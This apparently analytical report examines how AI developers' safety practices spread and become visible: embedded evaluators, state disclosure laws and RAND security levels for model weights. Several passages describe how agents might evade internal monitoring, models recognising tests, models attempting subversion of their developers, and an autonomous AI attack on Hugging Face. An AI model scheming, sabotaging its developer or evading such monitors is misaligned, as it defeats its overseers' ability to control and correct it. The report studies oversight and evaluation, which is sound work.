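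The offering gives only a rough idea of what investors think of Anthropic's safety commitments. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit structure could lead some of them to discount the stock. The offering then broke the record that SpaceX had set that month (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though US indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were willing to buy, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company without its safety commitments. The first-day price also predates the news of the training delay, which Amodei announced 11 days after trading began.

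### Whether the business model or the view of safety comes first

A developer's level of caution could also influence its business model, the reverse of the causation described so far. Cautious developers may sell access because they want to keep control, while less worried ones may publish their weights.

OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for launching its first paid interface in June 2020. It said that sales would help pay for its research, and that an interface felt inherently safer than an open release because the company could adjust access if harmful uses appeared. Both reasons favored a paid interface, so we can't infer from the decision which one mattered more.

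Meta offers a better test because it changed course. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them openly did not undercut its revenue. He also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released its new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open-source later versions.

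Zuckerberg may have become more worried as the models grew more capable. But Meta had also begun to spend enormous sums on AI, which gave it a new reason not to give competitors its best work. His stated view of safety matched Meta's commercial interest both times, and I give more weight to the interest. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that views can matter independently of commercial interest, because Anthropic kept its restrictions when dropping them would have helped sales.

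Meta's change also indicates that a new business model can let a developer adopt more of its competitors' practices, but only for models whose weights it keeps. Because Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark, it can filter requests, monitor use and withdraw the model. It can now copy practices from Anthropic or OpenAI that it could not have applied to a downloaded model. But it gained no control over the Llama models it had already published, which anyone with a copy can keep running.

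Companies don't always adopt the practices available to them. xAI sells access to its flagship models, so it could use every practice in the first column of the grid. Yet it scored below the open-weight developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The three highest scorers all keep their best models closed, but they are also rich Western companies with large safety teams. Nine companies are too few to show which of these traits explains their scores.

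## Making hidden practices visible to customers, rivals and the public

Much safety work is hidden from outsiders. They have little way of knowing, for example, whether xAI checks its customers and monitors use of its models as closely as Anthropic does.

One hidden practice is how developers monitor their own AI agents. These agents write code and run experiments on a company's servers, and the company uses monitoring software to look for sabotage or theft. Good monitoring can improve the company's reputation only after four steps. First, the company records what its agents did and what the monitor flagged. Second, someone independent checks the records. Third, the checker publishes the result in a form that readers can compare with results from other companies. Fourth, someone with power over the company, such as a large customer, a regulator or its own board, reacts.

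Some information about a practice is lost at each step before outsiders can react to it. Suppose a developer records 90% of what its agents do, an outside assessor checks half of those records, and the assessor can publish 60% of what they show. The public then sees 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of the practice. This is v in the formula for a developer's decision, and it is just below the 30% break-even point in the invented example of outside evaluation. Recording everything would raise v only to 30%, while letting the assessor check every record would double it to 54%. A company can therefore sincerely improve one step and look much the same from outside, because most of the loss happens at other steps.

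### Where the chain breaks

Sometimes there is no record to check. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. These runs are a likely place for bad habits to form, but the monitor's alerts could not have revealed any problems in them because the monitor did not cover them.

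A company can also keep records and describe them itself. Under the G7 countries' Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, every participating company answers the same questions. OpenAI says in its answers, published on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that it uses incident reports to identify risks and measures risk with both quantitative and qualitative methods. Readers can compare these answers with a rival's, but they can't tell from them whether the methods are any good.

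Independent findings may also be hard to compare. If one evaluator studies a training run at OpenAI and another studies research speed at Anthropic, a customer who reads both reports still can't tell which company is safer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, who argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. OpenAI says in its guide to third-party evaluations that the most useful reports specify which claim the evaluators set out to test.

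The last step fails if the readers have no stake in the result or no power over the company. A biologist may be alarmed by a weak misuse filter but have no contract to cancel. A bank that spends millions on the model has leverage, but the filter doesn't affect its work.

### From testing finished models to working inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing misses serious dangers. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could tamper with its successor during that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in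 a test is less reassuring.

Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems in the summer of 2026. The behaviour arose long before the stage of development that evaluators usually saw, so Apollo concludes that testing the final version could not have caught it.

Anthropic had already let METR see more than the finished model. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review of a February 2026 report, the reviewers also read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But reviewers who work from documents and answers depend on what the company supplies and may not know what else to ask for,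 while a reviewer working inside the company with a login to its systems can look for themselves.

### Two pledges and two programmes

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman matched the pledge on 12 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a direct response to Anthropic. Earlier, OpenAI had taken three months to follow Anthropic with a safety framework of its own.

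Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), team members can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

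OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. On 22 September it said that outside groups would assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no conditions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners.

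Three of the arrangements are clear enough to compare directly.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessment | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults |
| People and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
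| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports, which list the questions Apollo couldn't assess | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

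Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release, so Transluce can raise concerns with people who have the power to act even when the public sees only part of the evidence.

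Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI employee tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

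The other two agreements are very different. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and it has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI on a second study of monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

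### What the critics of OpenAI's version say

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI runs it voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise calls its own part of the programme "not comparable" to employee-like access.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the most specific complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff show evaluators their blind spots. This seems right, because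 evaluators who can ask only about systems they already know of will rarely hear about one that staff have stopped using.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All of this could be true even if the programme falls short of the pledge.

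The argument grew worse within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI intended to give. He was also disappointed at what he called an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access on offer insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. Apollo had already complained that the terms fell short of what it thinks such an evaluation needs to be credible, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

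The two sides may be describing the same offer. Chen spoke of "initial" access and Meinke of the "full scope", so the dispute depends largely on whether OpenAI had promised to widen access later. OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo on one point, because OpenAI offered multiple models and training checkpoints for the first stage alone. But the word "selected" in the announcement leaves the choice to OpenAI. Until the talks end, the safest conclusion is that OpenAI has announced embedded evaluation and put part of it into practice.

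It's also doubtful how much of this OpenAI copied from Anthropic. Altman's pledge looks like imitation, because it came so quickly. But the programme and its contracts may have been a response to the government, since OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and the government's end-of-December deadline for hiring outside auditors was approaching.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have matched either programme by early December. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Google DeepMind and Meta worked with METR on a May 2026 assessment that also covered OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have therefore let outsiders study more than a finished model. xAI took the much smaller step of agreeing to government testing in May. All three face the same White House deadline, so an announcement from any of them before the new year would be weak evidence that competition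 prompted it.

### How to design an embedded assessment

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after Altman's pledge, identifies seven things a developer and its evaluators have to settle: the scope of the assessment, how evaluators gather information, how long they stay, when in a model's development they work, the terms of engagement, what they can disclose, and whom they can warn if they find something serious.

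GovAI recommends that developers start with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and monitoring, and none of the four assessors focuses mainly on agents' permissions. Assessments lasting six weeks or four months are also not continuous, although Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

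Apollo proposes a way to make the results more definite. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims that the developer makes about safety. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it:

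1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning that led towards subversion.

Six weeks later, OpenAI adopted almost exactly these claims as the scope of Apollo's pilot. Apollo therefore got the scope it wanted, and the dispute is about whether it will see enough information to assess the claims.

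Access matters a great deal in testing the claim about internal use. A single clear attempt at subversion would refute the claim, but no sample can prove it. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a month could still have up to about a thousand attempts each month. The calculation also assumes that evaluators would recognise an attempt when they read one, and it doesn't apply if the company picks the transcripts.

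Claims like these would also make reports easier to compare. If evaluators tested the same four claims at every frontier developer, a reader could see which ones passed at each company, which failed and which nobody could assess. That would be more useful to a customer than several excellent reports on unrelated subjects.

Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Influence is the hardest of these to check from outside, because a company can give evaluators everything they ask for and still release the model on the planned date without acting on their findings.

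### What state laws force into view

Embedded evaluators need a developer's invitation, whereas California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes some disclosure mandatory for large frontier developers. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights and manage risks from internal use. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

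The law therefore requires developers to keep records they might not otherwise keep, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules partly offset the weakness of scorecards that rely on companies' own documents. But the law doesn't require developers to invite outside evaluators, and the incident reports and internal-use summaries go to officials rather than the public. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later find out what they left out.

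New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows five times as long, so New York's deadline leaves companies less time to decide how to present an incident.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Once the audits begin in 2028, these developers will not be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite auditors, and competitors will all bear the cost.

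How much an audit reveals will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If auditors judge each company against its own framework, a developer with vague promises will pass more easily than one with precise thresholds, which would give every developer a reason to promise less. Common minimum standards, such as GovAI's three areas or Apollo's four claims, would remove the advantage of being vague.

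The fines are unlikely to deter a large developer. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in both California and New York. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Any real pressure would have to come from publicity, penalties for further violations or later action by a regulator.

### Dependent evaluators, inspected work and attackers

Evaluators need money and access, and the developer often provides both. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which is large enough to survive losing one client but would presumably like to keep the business. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is even stranger. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

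Independent funding solves part of the problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need to please a paying client, but it still needs developers to give it access. Evaluators sometimes complain in public despite this dependence, as Apollo did while OpenAI was deciding how much access to grant. Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI resented the complaint. A smaller evaluator that relied on a single developer for access might have kept quiet.

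Evaluation can also lead a developer, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, to neglect whatever its evaluators can't see. The terms of Transluce's pilot could have this effect. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released ones. Public pressure will therefore fall on released models, even though internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Letting evaluators choose their own targets, as METR can within its assigned training run, should reduce the problem, because the developer can't know in advance which records they will open.

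Openness also creates security risks. Anthropic withholds some information because it could help malicious actors. A detailed account of how an agent can escape a monitor might help a thief or, if it ends up in training data, a later model. Attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators at the developer can be safer than sending them sensitive material, because they then work under the developer's security controls.

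Security does not justify every redaction. Anthropic, for example, cut parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed to keep information from competitors. Unless a report separates redactions made for security from those made for competitive reasons, the public cannot tell which concern led to each one. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the evaluator's conclusion and the reason for each redaction, and give the full evidence to a regulator or a board committee.

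### Has anyone changed course because of a finding?

Altman's pledge is the clearest reaction by a rival, but he was responding to another promise. No developer is publicly known to have changed a practice because an evaluator found a fault at a competitor. Practices that spread this way would be the most valuable, because companies would learn from each other's failures without repeating them.

NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. But Anthropic's shares rose strongly on their first day of trading, two weeks after METR published the assessment on 5 November. Investors may not have read it, or they may have liked it because faster research promises better products. If they liked it, publishing evidence of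 a danger would encourage the company to continue. Anthropic announced its training delay at the end of the month, but Amodei said no specific security incident or concern had prompted it.

There is even less evidence about customers. No customer is publicly known to have cancelled or moved a contract because of an embedded evaluator's findings. It is still early, because Transluce's pilot doesn't end until January and Apollo's two reports have not been published. Large customers may also raise such findings in private negotiations without outsiders knowing.

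The best example of a practice changing is at OpenAI, which was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the METR and Redwood researchers began their tests. By the time METR published the results in October, OpenAI could write in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitored every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might have closed the gap anyway, but the timing suggests that the testers helped. If so, it may have been because they showed the gap to people who could fix it, before customers or rivals had read about it. That is encouraging for faults that a developer can easily fix and would be embarrassed to leave alone, but an evaluator who concluded that OpenAI should stop a training run for three months would be asking for much more.

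## Protecting model weights and laboratories from theft

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't filter the thief's requests, monitor use or withdraw the model, much as if it had published the weights. The thief can also train away the model's refusals. Releasing a model only to trusted customers also achieves much less once someone untrustworthy has a copy.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explained that stealing a model's weights would save a thief the cost of training it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND already knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

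### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security tools |
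| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
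| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL4 a company builds its most important defences for the weights into hardware rather than relying on software alone. One such defence limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a 2-terabyte model, which gives the company time to notice. But that limit also allows only about 250,000 tokens per second, enough to serve 5,000 people at 50 tokens per second each. A service with a million simultaneous users would need a limit 200 times higher, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in under three hours. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others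 thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. SL4 was more achievable, but it depended partly on confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected processor. RAND thought companies could adopt this technology soon, although it was not yet ready for everyday use.

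The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some thought unnecessary or unworkable.

A year later, Thiergart (2025) estimated in a conference talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart thought a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work and others were much further behind. The estimate is informal because companies don't publish their levels, but Thiergart was well placed to make it as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to prepare the industry for the highest level.

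A company's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same, because RAND's levels depend on what attackers can do. If AI gives criminals skills that only states had in 2024, measures that once met SL3 may no longer stop them.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

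Under the draft, researchers would work in rooms without windows or wireless devices, on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in a more isolated "weight enclave", where programs could run only after they had passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Each enclave would have to fit in a single facility, and any data too large for its deliberately slow connections would have to travel on encrypted disks. These limits might make it impossible for a developer to train one model across several sites.

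Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's main processor, and that commercial chip makers don't plan for attackers with physical access to the hardware. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, writes that an SL5 data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes that the US government own such facilities and run them with private partners. Thirty billion dollars is about eight months of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026, but only about 3% of its computing commitments. Part of the money would presumably buy computing power that a developer needs anyway, so the extra cost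 of security could be much smaller.

The loss of research speed may matter more. Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information typical of secret government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively less productive. Suppose strict security slowed a developer's research by only 10%. The developer would fall another 1.2 months behind every year, whereas a one-off delay would set it back only once. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the developer's rivals would be 26% ahead on METR's measure after one year and 59% ahead after two.

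In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports building prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to find out how much productivity it would lose. It has not published a figure. Anthropic postponed the end of the project's first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", although running a finished model in isolation is much easier than doing research in isolation.

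These plans may come too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A model that could do that would be an obvious target for states, but the task force doesn't expect SL5 to be available before 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also concludes that, on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

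### What five developers promise

All five developers in the table below have written about protecting weights. Anthropic's entry comes from its July 2026 policy and October 2026 roadmap. The other entries come from the 2025 frameworks that METR listed as current that December, and those companies may have changed their promises since.

| Developer | Attacker or level named | Date | Outside check |
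|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Most attackers" for its own models, near SL4 as a recommendation to the industry | 1 July 2027 for most of an unpublished list of improvements | Review of some risk reports, and a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | None | None | Public summaries of internal and independent audits |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the danger, as recommendations | None | None named |
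| Meta | No level, and for the most dangerous models only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable | None | None named |
| xAI | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state | None | None named |

Anthropic is the only one of the five developers to set a date, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has succeeded, because it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list it keeps secret and will judge the result itself. Google DeepMind is the easiest to hold to a standard, because it names RAND security levels. But it describes them as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on what other companies do. OpenAI lists kinds of security controls but doesn't say which attackers they should stop.

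Nevo argues that these promises would be too weak even if the companies kept them. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Under RAND's definition of SL2, a criminal syndicate or an employee could probably steal such a model. The company reserved SL4 for models that could largely automate AI research.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

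Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sets the protections required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard never required protection against the most capable state hackers, but until May 2025 it covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". Eight days later it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections and released Claude Opus 4 under them.

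Anthropic defended the exclusion in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so it judged that they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

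Critics accused Anthropic of quietly lowering the standard at the last minute so that it could comply. They pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees could request access, and that Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. They also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outside hackers, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee can. One critic asked about executives at the cloud companies that run Claude, who can physically access the machines. Anthropic's side replied that the May change had excluded that threat too.

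Anthropic's argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. A small number of insiders can also pose a considerable risk. If 500 people had access, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting in someone who does, the chance of a theft in any year would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has published none showing that the true risk is negligible.

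The change also means that ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and RAND's experts widely agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

It is less clear why Anthropic made the change when it did. Its policy at the time barred it from releasing a model without the required safeguards, so if it could not meet the old standard, it would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or change the standard. This explanation would fit Karnofsky's account of the pressure such promises create, but the evidence for it is mainly the timing. Another possibility is that Anthropic noticed, while preparing for its first ASL-3 model, that the old footnote promised more than it thought necessary.

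### Security near SL4 as advice to the industry

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic said its next security standard, ASL-4, would protect weights from theft by states. The 2026 rewrite replaced such promises with two columns, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for its recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research, but it doesn't include that standard in its own plans. For models that pose the weapons risk, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and close monitoring of its internal work, but doesn't promise to reach a particular security level. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to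 following them unilaterally."

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the older policy had presented some of these recommendations as commitments Anthropic would meet on its own. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped to build better protection while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace.

That reasoning is sound if several companies have equally capable models, because a state that can't steal from one can steal from another. But like Meta's "uniquely enable" test, it lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. It is also weaker for a company with a clear lead, because that company's weights are the most worth stealing.

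In its policy, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's precaution if it has strong evidence that the precaution is significantly better than its own and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. This promise could easily apply to a misuse filter that a rival has published, but it would almost never apply to a rival's security, because a sensible rival would not let a competitor see enough of it.

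### Why security lags

Customers can test a chatbot's answers but not its developer's security. The harm from a theft also falls largely on people who aren't customers. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war. The weakness wouldn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

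Publishing more would only partly help outsiders judge a company's security, because details help attackers, but a company can safely describe some precautions. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to require a second person's approval for access to weights, search its premises for listening devices and set out fake weights as bait. An outside tester could also try to break into a company's systems with its permission and publish only the RAND security level its defences had reached, which would let buyers compare companies without helping attackers.

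Even with a trusted public rating, strict security would still be expensive and slow research. Thiergart suggests that governments reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Developers can also share the work of designing strong security. Security chiefs or their deputies from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the task force's draft, as did Google DeepMind's former security chief. This cooperation spreads security designs, but each company still has to decide whether to implement them.

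### How far trade secrets take a company

One objection is that companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, because a rival that stole a leading model could sell the same product without paying to train it. On this view, developers would spend heavily on security even if they cared nothing about the public.

A company with this motive will probably reach about SL3. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop industrial spies, criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, the thieves most likely to cost a company money. Thiergart's estimate that most developers were between SL2 and SL3 fits this explanation, but it would also fit if they had not had time to go further. Beyond SL3, costs rise steeply and the company gains less from each improvement. For example, a developer might lose no customers if a foreign intelligence service secretly used its stolen weights for military research.

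State hackers sometimes steal commercial secrets, so the boundary between state espionage and commercial theft isn't sharp. Operation Aurora, an attack revealed in 2010 and widely attributed to China, took trade secrets from Google and other American companies. Google later redesigned its internal network so that a device no longer gained access just by being in the office. A company that has suffered such a theft may pay for stronger security without outside pressure.

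The commercial motive to prevent theft could also grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to earn more of their money from AI research that their models do internally, and less from selling access to those models. A theft would then cost the company more, which might justify some SL4 measures on commercial grounds alone.

Research methods are also commercially valuable, and they are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and points out that a thief may learn a method from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network doesn't protect a secret that fits into a few lines of code. Restricting what researchers know to protect these methods may also protect the weights, but it slows the researchers' work.

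### The two incidents of October 2026

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

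On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

The two incidents reveal little about how well these companies protect their weights. A well-run developer stores its weights separately from its payroll records, so an intruder who can read salaries may still have to get past several defences to reach the weights. The intrusion does show that attackers can get into a leading developer through a supplier's software, and RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself. Stolen salary records and messages could also help a spy decide whom to bribe or blackmail.

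If the accusation against the engineer is true, the case shows that an insider can do damage without accessing the weights. A recorder in a conference room could capture executives discussing a new training method, for example. Searching for such devices is one of RAND's SL3 measures and was on Anthropic's 2024 list of plans, but OpenAI has not said how it discovered this one. The arrest would suggest that OpenAI's security was working if a routine search found the recorder, but if someone found it by chance, there may be other recorders that haven't been found.

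## Promises to pause development

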